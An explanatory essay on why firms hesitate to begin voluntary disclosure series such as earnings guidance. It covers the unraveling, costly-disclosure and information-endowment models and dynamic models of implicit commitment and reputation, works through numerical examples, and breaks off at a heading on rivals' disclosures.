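# Why firms avoid starting disclosure series and what happens when they stop

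## Why silence can carry news

Voluntary disclosure is information that a firm publishes although no rule requires it. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the theory, lists quarterly statements, annual reports and proxy statements among the disclosures that rules do require. Managers can choose whether to publish other figures that investors would like to see. For example, a software company might voluntarily tell investors what share of its customers renewed their contracts last year. If it publishes the renewal rate every year, it has a disclosure series, which is the same figure published at repeated dates, so outsiders notice when one is missing.

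Earnings guidance is a firm's own public forecast of its coming profit, usually for a quarter or a year. For example, a shoe retailer might announce in February that it expects to earn between $1.10 and $1.20 a share in the three months to April. *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, distinguishes withdrawing a forecast from giving up guidance altogether, because a firm that withdraws a forecast may resume guiding once its situation becomes clearer.

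Firms that have never given guidance seldom begin, even when they have a reason to. Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013), in *Shaping Liquidity*, followed American companies that lost a stock analyst because the analyst's brokerage had closed its research department, which had nothing to do with the companies' own prospects. The companies' shares became harder to trade. Those with a history of quarterly guidance gave more of it, and most of the effect on their shares disappeared within a quarter. For companies without such a history, the effect lasted. The data included 737 of these companies, but only 57 firms gave guidance for the first time in the quarter after losing an analyst. The researchers infer that the rest judged the costs of committing to regular disclosure greater than the benefits.

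Any such costs depend partly on how investors interpret a firm's silence. Economists first worked this out for a single date, with no earlier figures to compare and no later ones to expect.

### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may label the box with the exact number or a vaguer truth such as "at least three", or leave it unlabelled, but he may not lie. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box reasons that a seller with any apples would have gained by saying so on the label, so the box must be empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with more would have printed a higher number. Buyers assume the lowest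 number consistent with the label, so the seller does best to print the real number.

Grossman asked what a law compelling disclosure adds to a law against lying. He studied a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again, the case where one would most expect concealment, and found that the disclosure law adds nothing there.

Economists call the result unraveling. Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and managers know it but investors do not. If no firm published, investors would pay 50 for each of them, and every firm worth more than 50 would gain by publishing. The firms still silent would then be worth 25 on average, so those worth between 25 and 50 would publish too. The remaining silent firms would be worth 12.5 on average, and the process would repeat. Stanford's Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, applies the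 same steps to students' grades and explains why the process cannot stop halfway. It could stop at a value T above 0 only if T equaled the average of all the values below it, but that average is always less than T, so only a firm worth exactly 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves the same result for a salesman and a buyer. Milgrom notes that his argument is essentially Grossman's, with a slightly different definition of equilibrium. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but misreport none. Since he could always disclose everything, the report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average. An estimate that is never too low, and right on average, is never too high either, so the salesman has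 in effect told the buyer everything that matters. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as extreme skepticism. He also excludes a buyer who resolves to ignore all reports, because this would be against the buyer's own interest.

The argument assumes that disclosure is truthful, that it is free, and that outsiders know the firm has the figure. It also assumes that outsiders reason as Grossman's buyers do, which only evidence can confirm or refute. Truthfulness is a fair assumption for an audited number. Grossman defends it by noting that where checking is cheap, an honest seller will guarantee his claim, and buyers will treat a seller who offers no guarantee as if he had claimed nothing. Verrecchia is less comfortable with the assumption for forward-looking information, which outsiders find harder to check. Earnings guidance is information of this kind. Most later theory keeps truthfulness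 and drops one of the other assumptions.

### When publishing costs something

Verrecchia himself supplied the standard model of costly disclosure in 1983. Publishing costs the firm a fixed amount c, whatever the figure turns out to be. In Smith's simplified version a firm publishes if its value minus c is higher than the price investors put on silence. This produces a disclosure threshold, the value above which a firm publishes and below which it stays silent. A firm exactly at the threshold T does equally well either way, so

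T − c = the average of all values below T.

If firm values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average value below the threshold T is T/2. The threshold is therefore 2c, and investors price a silent firm at c. If publishing costs c = 10, firms worth more than 20 publish. A firm worth 15 would net only 5 by publishing, but it gets 10 by staying silent. Investors know that silent firms are worth at most 20, but they can't tell a firm worth 15 from one worth 5, so they price both at 10, the average of everything from 0 to 20.

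A cost of 30 moves the threshold to 60, so some better-than-average firms also stay silent, and at a cost of 50 or more no firm publishes. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, restates Verrecchia's results that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold and that more precise information lowers it, because withholding a precise figure hurts the firm more.

Smith concludes that publishing changes the prices of individual firms but cannot raise the average, because investors price the silent firms correctly as a group. With c = 10, four firms in five publish and pay 10 each, so the average firm ends up 8 worse off than if none could publish. A firm that did not yet know its own figure would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing it.

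Of the possible costs of disclosure, Verrecchia finds proprietary cost the most compelling. This is the harm a disclosure does because rivals or others can use it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a theoretical paper on how managers choose between the two kinds, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. For example, a chemical company that publishes its profit margin on one product tells competitors which product to copy. Smith points to research on cases where managers clearly have information but withhold it: firms black out parts of contracts that they must file with the U.S. securities regulator, and managers on conference calls decline questions that ask for sums of money, places or times. He also repeats a common criticism of the 1983 model, that it keeps the cost the same however good the figure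 is. A high margin would presumably attract more imitators than a mediocre one.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether the figure exists

Proprietary cost cannot explain every silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, observed that managers often have information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. He set out to explain why they are reluctant to publish this information too.

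One explanation from this work drops the assumption that outsiders know the firm's information endowment, meaning whether it has the figure. Milgrom had already noticed how strong his own assumption was, since it lets his buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed investors who cannot tell whether managers are silent because they know nothing or because they know something bad. Some firms then publish and some do not. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test occasionally gives no clear result. He announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers cannot distinguish his silence from that of a seller whose test was inconclusive.

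The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Keep the firm whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, make publishing free again, and let q be the probability that the firm has no figure. A firm without a figure has no way to prove that it lacks one. If T is the threshold, the silent firms are a mixture:

- firms with no figure, a share q of all firms, worth 50 on average;
- firms that have a figure below T and hide it, a share (1 − q)·T/100 of all firms, worth T/2 on average.

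Investors price a silent firm at the average of this mixture:

P = [50q + (1 − q)·T²/200] ÷ [q + (1 − q)·T/100].

A firm exactly at the threshold gets T if it publishes and P if it does not, and it must be indifferent, so P = T. Substituting T for P and multiplying out leaves a quadratic equation,

(1 − q)·T² + 200q·T − 10,000q = 0,

whose positive root simplifies to

T = 100·√q / (1 + √q).

This number is both the disclosure threshold and the price of a silent firm. The table gives it for four values of q, along with the makeup of the silent group among 1,000 firms.

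| Chance that a firm has no figure (q) | Threshold, and price of silence | Silent firms with no figure | Silent firms hiding a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 500 | 207 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 100 | 216 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 10 | 90 |

Silence lowers a firm's price more when outsiders are surer that a figure exists. At q = 0.5, investors value a firm that publishes nothing at about 41, not far below the 50 they would pay if they knew it had no figure. At q = 0.1, they value it at about 24. The price falls because the number of firms with an innocent reason for silence drops from 500 to 100, and their average value of 50 had been holding the price up. The number of firms hiding something is almost the same in both rows, at 207 and 216. As q approaches zero, the price of a silent firm also approaches zero, and unraveling returns.

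Firms that really have no figure lose money as a result. At q = 0.5 each sells for about 9 less than its average worth of 50, and their combined loss equals the combined gain of the 207 firms that are hiding a figure. Verrecchia remarks that doubt about whether information exists works like a disclosure cost, since both allow a firm with poor news to withhold it.

The two cases differ in which firms stay silent. When publishing has a cost, even above-average firms may stay silent, as the example with a cost of 30 showed. When disclosure is free and there is doubt about the figure, the threshold always lies below the average, so every firm with better-than-expected news publishes. Smith adds that raising the whole range of possible values, say to between 100 and 200, doesn't change the share of firms that publish, because investors judge a figure against what they already expected. He uses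 this to question empirical work that assumes more profitable firms will disclose more. Under the theory, a firm that everyone knows is profitable has no special reason to publish.

In this model, bad news from another source can also lead a firm to break its silence. Suppose q is 0.5 and a firm worth 30 has kept quiet, with its shares priced at 41. If investors then hear bad news elsewhere and mark the firm down to 10, the firm gains by disclosing that it is worth 30. Jung and Kwon note that investors can learn from such a correction that the managers had the information and were withholding it.

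### Which explanation fits which silence

Smith decides which model fits a setting by asking whether outsiders can doubt that managers have the information. They can hardly doubt it for a filed contract, or for the profits of a company's divisions, which its internal accounts record, so a cost of disclosure is the likelier reason for withholding. Drug trials better fit the model in which outsiders are unsure whether managers have news, because outsiders cannot predict when results will arrive. Rivals can also do little with news of a successful drug, because the drug gives its maker monopoly power.

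Earnings guidance fits neither model neatly. The Blue Sky researchers draw from Dye and Verrecchia the prediction that firms stop giving guidance when their news is bad, as a threshold implies. But Smith questions whether a firm could lack worthwhile information about its own earnings. If not, the chance q that a firm has no information is close to zero. Silence should then sharply lower a firm's share price, and nearly every firm should give guidance unless publishing costs it something. Managers also give guidance when the news is bad. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who estimated voluntary disclosure models on real forecasts and could not reproduce how often managers forecast bad results.

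In his view, these models go wrong by assuming that managers care only about today's share price. Managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits from shareholders who learn of trouble late, and either motive can make it worthwhile to publish a figure that lowers the price today.

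## Why a first disclosure makes later silence costlier

Investors value a silent firm less when they are more certain that it has a figure to hide. The single-date models take that certainty as given. But most firms face the same investors year after year, and a firm that published its customer renewal rate last year has shown that it can measure that rate. Einhorn and Ziv (2008), in *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, modeled what happens when firms repeatedly decide whether to publish.

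Their main result is that a firm that publishes private information makes an implicit commitment to publish similar information later. The commitment is an expectation created by past disclosure, not by a promise. The firm can still stop, but investors will then value it less than if it had stayed silent from the start. Managers foresee this, so they are less willing to publish in the first place.

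### What carries over from one year to the next

Iván Marinovic of Stanford gives a short version of the theory in his lecture slides, *Estimating Disclosure Models* (2020), which leave out the cost of publishing that Einhorn and Ziv include. Each year then follows the single-date model in which outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has a figure. After seeing the figure or the silence, investors also revise their estimate of the chance that the firm will have a figure next year.

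In this version, the firm's information endowment carries over from one year to the next. A company that has built a system for tracking renewals will probably still have it next year, and a company without one will probably still lack it. The figure itself does not carry over, so investors cannot use a good number this year to predict next year's.

Marinovic describes this with two probabilities of having no figure next year, one for a firm that has none now and the other for a firm that has a figure now. If they are equal, this year's behaviour doesn't help predict next year, and each year repeats the single-date problem. If a firm with no figure now is more likely than a firm with one to have none next year, a manager who has a figure can gain by appearing to have none.

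Once a firm publishes a number, it can no longer pretend it had none. Silence leaves open whether the firm had a number and makes it somewhat more likely that it didn't. In *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, a Tel Aviv University working paper, Bird (2018) remarks that the only valuable reputation in Einhorn and Ziv's model is one for being uninformed, because it makes bad results easier to conceal.

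The cost of publishing adds to firms' reluctance to start. A firm that has published once will publish more often afterwards, to avoid the low share price that follows silence, and it pays the cost each time. Everyone in Einhorn and Ziv's model already knows this cost, so a firm proves nothing by paying it. Bird concludes that the commitment to publish more often lowers the firm's future profits and brings it no benefit.

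### A two-year example

The single-date example can be extended to two years. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Einhorn and Ziv or Marinovic. A firm's value in each year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and its value in year 2 does not depend on its value in year 1. Publishing is free. In year 1, the chance q that a firm has no figure is 0.5. A firm that has a figure in year 1 has one in year 2 with probability 0.9, and a firm that has none in year 1 still has none in year 2 with probability 0.9. The manager cares equally about the share price in each year.

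It is easiest to begin with year 2. No later year follows, so the single-date formula applies, with whatever value of q investors then hold:

T = 100·√q / (1 + √q).

**If the firm published in year 1**, investors know that it had a figure, so the chance that it has none in year 2 is 0.1. The formula gives a price of 100 × 0.316 / 1.316 = 24.0 for a silent firm, and a firm with a figure publishes it if it is above 24.

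**If the firm was silent in year 1**, investors must work out how likely it is that it had nothing to publish. This depends on the year 1 threshold, which is still unknown. Take 50 as a guess and check it afterwards. Among 1,000 firms, 500 have no figure. Of the 500 that have one, the 250 worth less than 50 hide it. So 500 of the 750 silent firms, or two thirds, really have no figure. The chance that a silent firm has none in year 2 is

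(2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.1) = 0.633,

and the formula gives 100 × 0.796 / 1.796 = 44.3.

Investors thus price the same silence in year 2 at 24 or at 44, depending only on whether the firm published the year before.

In year 1, the manager doesn't expect to lose the full 20-point difference, because he may have a good figure in year 2 and publish it anyway. A manager who has a figure in year 1 faces four possibilities.

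| What the firm has in year 2 | Chance | Points lost by having published in year 1 | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 10% | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| A figure below 24 | 22% | 20.3 | 4.4 |
| A figure between 24 and 44 | 18% | 10.1 on average | 1.9 |
| A figure above 44 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 8.3 |

In the third row, the firm publishes its figure because silence would earn it only 24. If it had been silent in year 1, it could have hidden the same figure and received 44.

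Publishing in year 1 therefore costs about 8 points in year 2, and a manager publishes only if it raises the year 1 price by at least that much. The price of silence in year 1 is the average of 500 firms worth 50 and 250 firms worth 25, which is 41.7. Adding 8.3 gives 50.0, which confirms the guess. (Solved to another decimal place, the threshold is 49.9.)

In the single-date example the threshold for publishing was 41. Now a firm worth 45 stays silent even though publishing would raise its price today from about 42 to 45. The number of firms that publish in year 1 falls from 293 in 1,000 to 250.

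Investors who reason correctly must be right on average, so the expected year 2 price of the silent firms as a group should be 50. A silent firm that was hiding a figure can expect a price of 58.3 in year 2, and one that had no figure can expect 45.9. There are twice as many silent firms without a figure as there are hiding one, so the group average is (58.3 + 2 × 45.9) / 3. This is 50 to within rounding, which supports the arithmetic.

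The other check uses Marinovic's formula. Rearranged, it puts the gap between the year 1 threshold and the price of silence at

(1 − 0.1/0.633) × 9.8 = 8.3.

Investors assign a 0.1 chance to the firm having no figure in year 2 after a disclosure, and a 0.633 chance after a silence. A manager who does have a figure in year 2 gains 9.8 on average from being able to hide it and receive 44.3.

After publishing, a firm can expect a year 2 price of exactly 50, the average worth of a firm. A silent firm can expect to be overpriced by the 8 points that a publishing firm gives up. This overpricing comes at the expense of firms that really have no figure, whose expected price of 45.9 is below their worth.

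### How binding the commitment is

In this model, publishing in year 1 raises from 56% to 76% the chance that a firm with a year 2 figure will publish it. A firm that published in year 1 still prefers silence if its year 2 figure is below 24. A series can therefore end even when managers and investors all reason correctly, either because the figure is bad or because the firm no longer has one.

Including firms without a figure, 68% of those that published in year 1 publish in year 2, compared with 20% of those that did not. Marinovic notes that real disclosure decisions are also highly correlated from one period to the next, and that repeating the single-date model would produce no such correlation.

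But correlation alone does not establish an implicit commitment. In the example, much of the correlation arises because firms that had a figure tend to have one again. *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* offers a different explanation, in which investors are unsure how profitable a firm is and change their minds slowly. Managers decide whether to publish by comparing their news with what investors expect, so slow-moving expectations produce similar decisions year after year. The study estimates its model on earnings forecasts and finds that the persistence of forecasting decisions would fall by 17% to 27% if investors knew each firm's profitability. Most of the persistence therefore has other causes, and *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* attributes much of it to the past decision itself.

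### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The result depends on several assumptions. Each row of the table gives the solution to the example with one of them changed, which shows how much that assumption matters. Prices and thresholds are rounded to whole points.

| Setting | Single-date threshold | Price of year 2 silence after publishing | Price of year 2 silence after silence | Year 1 threshold |
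|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 41 | 24 | 44 | 50 |
| Having or lacking a figure persists with probability 0.7 | 41 | 35 | 43 | 46 |
| It persists with probability 0.5, so the past is no guide | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| The manager gives the year 2 price half the weight | 41 | 24 | 45 | 46 |
| Investors start out nearly sure that the firm has a figure (q = 0.1) | 24 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| Investors start out thinking that the firm probably has none (q = 0.7) | 46 | 24 | 46 | 55 |
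| Audited accounts reveal the year 1 value before year 2 | 41 | 24 | 41 | 48 |

Lower persistence weakens the effect, because a disclosure is then less informative about next year. The effect disappears at a probability of 0.5. An impatient manager also publishes more readily, and one who cared only about today's price would use the single-date threshold of 41.

These movements match Einhorn and Ziv's predictions about which firms will be most reluctant to start. They expect more reluctance from firms in stable, predictable business and information environments, where a firm that can produce a figure this year can presumably produce it next year too. This corresponds to high persistence in the example. They also expect more reluctance from managers with long horizons, who put more weight on later prices, and from managers who strongly dislike risk. The example doesn't include risk aversion,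 but it suggests why risk-averse managers would be reluctant, since publishing in year 1 lowers the worst price the manager can receive in year 2 from 44 to 24.

Their remaining prediction is about firms with a long history of silence and impressive past results. Long silence persuades investors that a firm probably has nothing to publish, as in the row where q is 0.7. Publishing would end that belief, so the threshold rises by more than 9 points to 55, above the average value of 50. Some firms with better-than-expected news therefore keep quiet when they have a later year to consider, whereas all such firms publish in the single-date model with free disclosure.

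Good past results probably matter because they change how investors interpret earlier silence. In the last row, audited accounts eventually reveal each firm's year 1 value. If a silent firm turns out to have been worth 80, investors conclude that its manager had no figure, since he would have published an 80. They then put the chance that he has none in year 2 at 0.9 and value the firm at 49 if he is silent again. If the accounts show a value of 30, investors can't tell whether he was hiding it or had no figure, and they value the firm at 41 if he is silent again. A firm with good results and no record of disclosure therefore has the most valuable reputation for ignorance and loses the most by publishing.

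The last row also relaxes an assumption Marinovic calls strong, that only the manager's disclosure ever reveals the value. The threshold falls only from 50 to 48. He calls the assumption that values are independent from year to year equally strong. If good years tended to follow good years, publishing a good figure would also raise the year 2 price, which would offset part of the 8 points.

The argument is weakest in the row where q is 0.1. If investors are nearly sure that a firm has the figure, it has little reputation for ignorance to protect, and the threshold rises by only about 5 points. Smith's doubt that a firm could lack information about its own earnings applies here. But he also allows a broader reading, in which an "uninformed" manager may be one who does not care about the share price or cannot credibly convey what he knows. A firm whose managers have a lasting policy of ignoring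 the share price would fit that reading, because investors could learn nothing about its news from its silence.

Estimates from real forecasts suggest that investors have reason to be unsure why a firm is silent. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, in *How often do managers withhold information?*, fitted annual earnings forecasts to a model in which having or lacking information tends to persist from year to year. They estimate that managers face some obstacle to disclosing 35% of the time, and that managers who could disclose withhold 17% of the time. Out of 100 opportunities, managers would therefore be unable to forecast in 35, withhold in 11 and forecast in 54. About a quarter of the silences would be deliberate, compared with a third in year 1 of the example. Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022), in *The dynamics of concealment*, used a model in which managers build reputations. They estimate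 that managers know more than outsiders about half the time and that firms conceal information about 40% of the time. Nobody observes what managers know, so these estimates depend on the models, and the difference between the two studies is a fair indication of how much.

A firm's low price after it stops disclosing need not last. Suppose, for simplicity, that managers look only at the current year's price and that a firm publishes once and then stays silent. Investors price the firm at 24 in the first silent year. That silence makes it more likely that the firm no longer has a figure to publish, so they price it at 37 the next year and 43 the year after. Most of the penalty falls in the first year of silence.

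Marinovic and Varas (2014) model costly disclosure in *The Timing and Frequency of Corporate Disclosures*. In their model, firms settle into a regular timetable, and a firm's share price falls sharply if it misses an expected disclosure.

### When outsiders do not know what disclosure costs

In Bird's model, an implicit commitment arises even though there is no doubt that every firm has a figure. Publishing the figure has a cost, as in Verrecchia's model, but in Bird's only the firm knows its own cost. The cost stays the same in both years, and the firm cannot prove what it is.

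Suppose again that values run from 0 to 100, and that at a single date half of firms have no disclosure cost and half have a cost of 20. If investors knew each firm's cost, they would price a silent firm with no cost at 0, because unraveling would apply to it, and a silent firm with a cost of 20 at 20. When they cannot tell the firms apart, under Bird's formula they price silence at the square root of the average squared cost, which is √200, or about 14.

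Firms with no disclosure cost gain when investors can't tell which firms have one. Their threshold for publishing is 14 instead of 0, so they can hide their worst figures among those of firms that find disclosure expensive. Firms with a cost of 20 get a lower price when silent than they would if investors knew their cost, and they publish more, with a threshold of 34 instead of 40.

Investors' valuation of a silent firm depends on what they believe about its cost of disclosing. If they think there is an 80% chance that it has no cost, they value it at 9. If they think the chance is only 20%, they value it at 18. Publishing a figure makes them think the firm's cost is lower, because firms with low costs publish figures that firms with high costs would withhold. A company that publishes a mediocre profit margin, for example, suggests that it has little to fear from competitors who read it.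 If it withholds the margin next year, investors will find it harder to believe that fear of competitors is the reason.

So far this resembles Einhorn and Ziv's account, but in Bird's model a first disclosure also brings a benefit. Disclosure costs reduce the firm's value, so investors will pay more for a firm they think can disclose cheaply.

A numerical example shows that this benefit can be large enough to make every firm publish in year 1. Suppose 80% of firms have no disclosure cost, 20% have a cost of 10, and each year's profit is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 110. Any cost from year 1 comes out of the firm's value at the end of year 2. A firm with a cost of 10 and the lowest possible profit has the most reason to stay silent.

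- If it stays silent when all others publish, Bird assumes that investors think the worst. They assume it has the lowest profit and the highest cost, and expect its year 2 value to be 52. This is the average profit of 60 minus 8, because a firm with that cost would publish in year 2 about 80% of the time.
- If it publishes, investors learn nothing about its cost, since every firm is publishing. They expect the average year 2 value of all firms, which is 56.4.

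Publishing raises the firm's year 1 price by 4.4 but reduces its year 2 value by 10. The firm publishes if its managers value a point in year 2 at no more than 0.44 of a point in year 1. The other firms have more to gain or less to lose by publishing, so they publish too. This unraveling differs from Grossman's because firms publish poor profits to avoid looking like firms with high costs.

Managers who weigh both years equally do not all behave this way. Under Bird's formula, the 80% of firms with no cost would still publish every profit, however low, if the other firms' cost was below about 15. The firms with a cost would publish only their better profits.

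For a wider range of cases with equal weights, Bird compares how often firms publish in year 1 with how often they would publish if there were only one year. Under certain conditions on how costs vary among firms, those with costs below some level publish more often and those above it less often. High-cost firms hold back partly because the commitment is more expensive for them and partly because they know investors will learn the true cost of the first disclosure by the end of year 2.

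Bird presents this as a disagreement with Einhorn and Ziv, in whose model looking ahead always reduces disclosure. His result depends on narrow assumptions: profits are spread evenly, no firm's cost exceeds a quarter of the range of profits, and firms exist for exactly two years. He notes that full disclosure depends on a known last year, because this prevents a high-cost firm from credibly committing never to disclose. A firm that expected to continue indefinitely might be able to establish such a policy.

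He also considers the case where the burden of disclosure falls on the manager personally, for example because she dislikes dealing with investors, and doesn't reduce the firm's value. Shareholders then have no reason to pay more for a firm whose manager finds disclosure easy. Every manager would rather they believed she finds it hard, since they will then judge her later silence less harshly. The benefit of a first disclosure disappears, and both managers who find disclosure easy and those who find it hard publish less in year 1 than they would if there were no year 2.

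## Models in which starting costs less, and the effect of rivals

In several models, including Bird's, a first disclosure brings the firm a benefit as well as a commitment. The benefit depends on what investors remember from one year to the next. In Einhorn and Ziv's model, investors remember whether the firm could produce a figure, which makes later silence more harmful to the firm. Investors may also remember how well the firm was doing, or whether its manager was willing to publish bad news, and either memory can make later silence less harmful.

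### Publishing now to stay silent later

Aghamolla and An (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure with Evolving News*, assume that the manager always knows the firm's profitability and pays a cost each time he publishes it. Profitability changes gradually over the model's two years, so the first year's level partly predicts the second's. Between the two years the firm pays a dividend, which gives investors a rough idea of how the firm did. The manager wants to maximize the sum of the two years' share prices.

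The paper proves that some managers will publish even though silence would give them a higher price that year. These managers accept the lower price because investors will treat them better if they are silent the year after.

A simplified example without the dividend shows the size of the trade. Suppose a firm's value in year 1 is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, and that by year 2 it changes by anything from −20 to +20, again with equal chances. Publishing costs 10. If there were only one year, Verrecchia's formula would put the threshold at 120. With two years the threshold is about 114. A firm worth 114 has these choices in year 1:

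- If it publishes, investors price it at 104, which is 114 minus the cost. In year 2 they know where it started, so they price it at 104 if it is silent.
- If it stays silent, investors price it at 107, the average of all firms worth less than 114. In year 2 they know only that it started somewhere below 114, and they price a second silence at 96.

Publishing lowers the firm's price by 3 points in year 1. But if year 2 is bad, the firm can then stay silent and get a price of 104 instead of 96, and it can still publish if year 2 is good. This raises its expected year 2 price from 106 to 109, which makes up for the loss. Firms worth between 114 and 117 all publish, even though silence would have given them a higher price in year 1.

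The firm is also less likely to publish in year 2 if it published in year 1 (50%) than if it stayed silent (69%). Aghamolla and An predict that, in general, a firm's disclosures at successive dates are negatively correlated. In a three-year version that they solved numerically, the longer a firm has been publishing, the larger the improvement it needs before it will publish again. If a firm stays silent year after year, investors become so pessimistic that even a small improvement is worth publishing.

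Einhorn and Ziv predict the opposite because investors in their model are unsure about different things. In Aghamolla and An's model, investors know that the manager has a figure, so he has no reason to stay silent to keep them thinking he might not have one. But they don't know last year's figure unless he published it, whereas Einhorn and Ziv's investors learn each year's result when the year ends. Aghamolla and An show that their effect disappears if the dividend reveals profitability exactly, or if one year's profitability does not help to predict the next.

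They offer the model as an explanation of why firms so often publish news that lowers their share price. But their theorem compares the price after publishing with the price if the firm had stayed silent, which nobody observes. A fall from the previous day's price is also consistent with older theories. In Verrecchia's model, if publishing costs 10 and firm values range from 0 to 100, a firm worth 25 publishes even though its price falls from 42 to 15, because its price would have fallen to 10 if it had stayed silent.

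The result may hold even if disclosure costs nothing. Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz (2023), in *Disclosing a Random Walk*, study a firm whose value drifts unpredictably and whose manager learns that value only some of the time. The manager sometimes publishes news that lowers investors' opinion of the firm, because this reduces their uncertainty about the firm later.

### A reputation for openness

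Beyer and Dye (2012), in *Reputation management and the disclosure of earnings forecasts*, study the manager's reputation with investors. A "forthcoming" manager publishes every forecast he receives, while a "strategic" manager publishes only when it serves him, considering both the share price and his reputation for being forthcoming. Publishing an unfavourable forecast improves this reputation, because a strategic manager has more reason to hide it. The reputational benefit can be strong enough that strategic managers publish even their worst forecasts.

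Beyer and Dye's first version of the model failed. Dye told Kellogg Insight (*Managing Managers' Reputations*, 2013) that they had treated each manager as permanently forthcoming or permanently strategic, and had expected strategic managers to publish only figures above some cutoff. But publishing a figure below the cutoff would then prove that a manager was forthcoming, so a strategic manager with a figure just below it would gain by publishing.

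A strategic manager can gain substantially by convincing investors that he is forthcoming. Suppose that values run from 0 to 100, half of firms have no figure each year, and investors think that half of managers are forthcoming. If investors become certain that a manager is forthcoming, his firm's price if he stays silent next year rises from 45 to 50. A strategic manager can expect to gain nearly 4 points next year while giving up almost nothing this year. Beyer and Dye solved this problem by letting managers be forthcoming in some periods and strategic in others, so that one bad forecast improves a manager's reputation without making investors certain that he is forthcoming.

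Managers can then use up the reputation they have built. Dye's extreme example is Bernard Madoff, whose good name among investors helped his fraud grow. In the model, the managers most likely to behave strategically in the future publish more forecasts now than those likely to be forthcoming. The market price of silent firms also rises as managers care more about reputation, presumably because managers publish more of their bad forecasts and so hide fewer of them by staying silent.

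This benefit competes with Einhorn and Ziv's cost. A firm that publishes a poor figure shows that it can produce one, which makes its next silence look worse, and that its manager may be candid, which makes the silence look better. The single-date formula can include both. Let q again be the chance that a firm has no figure and let f be the chance that its manager is forthcoming. Only strategic managers hide figures, so the price of silence becomes

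T = 100·(√(1 + h) − 1) / h, where h = (1 − q)(1 − f) / q.

| Investors' belief that the manager is forthcoming (f) | Price of silence if q = 0.5 | Price of silence if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41 | 24 |
| 50% | 45 | 30 |
| 90% | 49 | 42 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 |

In the two-year example of the implicit commitment, if a firm publishes in the first year and is silent in the second, its price in the second year is 24 instead of 44. To raise it back to 44, investors would have to be about 94% sure that the manager publishes whatever information he has. A single bad forecast seldom makes them that sure, and a good first figure adds little or no trust, since strategic managers publish good figures too. Reputation therefore helps firms most when they have already published bad news.

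Evidence from other settings suggests that managers can earn credibility. *Forecast Withdrawals and Reporting Reputation* (2022) reports that managers who withdrew a forecast became more credible once they resumed guidance, while those who revised theirs did not. Gropp, Karapandza and Opferkuch (2016), in *The Forward-looking Disclosures of Corporate Managers*, do not assume that disclosures are truthful. In their model, managers can mislead investors, who find out afterwards. Managers of opaque and profitable firms publish accurately to keep their credibility, and managers of transparent firms with high disclosure costs stay silent. They then counted forward-looking statements in annual reports. Among firms without a credit rating, which they treat as opaque, the more profitable ones made more such statements. The link was much weaker among rated firms. This fits the model, but the count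 does not measure whether the statements were accurate.

Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, suppose that shareholders may sue a firm for hiding bad news. Silence then becomes reassuring, and firms publish less good news.

### Why a late disclosure can look better

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Not Only What but Also When*, show that investors may value a late disclosure more highly than an early one, even though a firm that has put off its first disclosure might worry that investors will ask what it was hiding.

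Guttman and colleagues' model has two dates and two pieces of information, such as the results of two drug trials. At each date the company has some chance of learning each result it does not yet know, and outsiders cannot see when it learns one. It can publish either result, both or neither. If by the second date it has published one good result and nothing about the other trial, the share price depends on what investors think of the missing result. They prove that this price is at least as high when the company published the good result at the second date as when it did so at the first.

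To see why, suppose results can be worth anything from 0 to 100 and investors value the missing result at 41, because the company either doesn't have it or is hiding a result worth less than 41. Suppose also that at the first date, a company that knew only one result would have published it if it was worth more than 20.

If the good result came out late, the company may already have known the other result at the first date, but it would have published that result then if it was worth between 20 and 41. Investors can therefore rule out that case, which raises their estimate of 41 because every value in it is lower. Investors cannot make this deduction if the good result came out early, because a company that knew both results could have published the better one and hidden the other.

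The difference may be small. If the company has a 29% chance of learning each result at each date, so that half of companies still lack any given result at the end, the estimate rises from 41.4 to 42.5. It would rise by less with a first-date threshold closer to 41.

In this model, a company publishes each result once and nobody expects it to publish that result again, so there is no series. Waiting does a firm less harm, so it has less reason to hurry, but the model does not reduce the harm from later silence. The managers who publish early are those who care more about the current share price, for example because they are about to issue shares or because another firm may take theirs over.

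### When rivals publish

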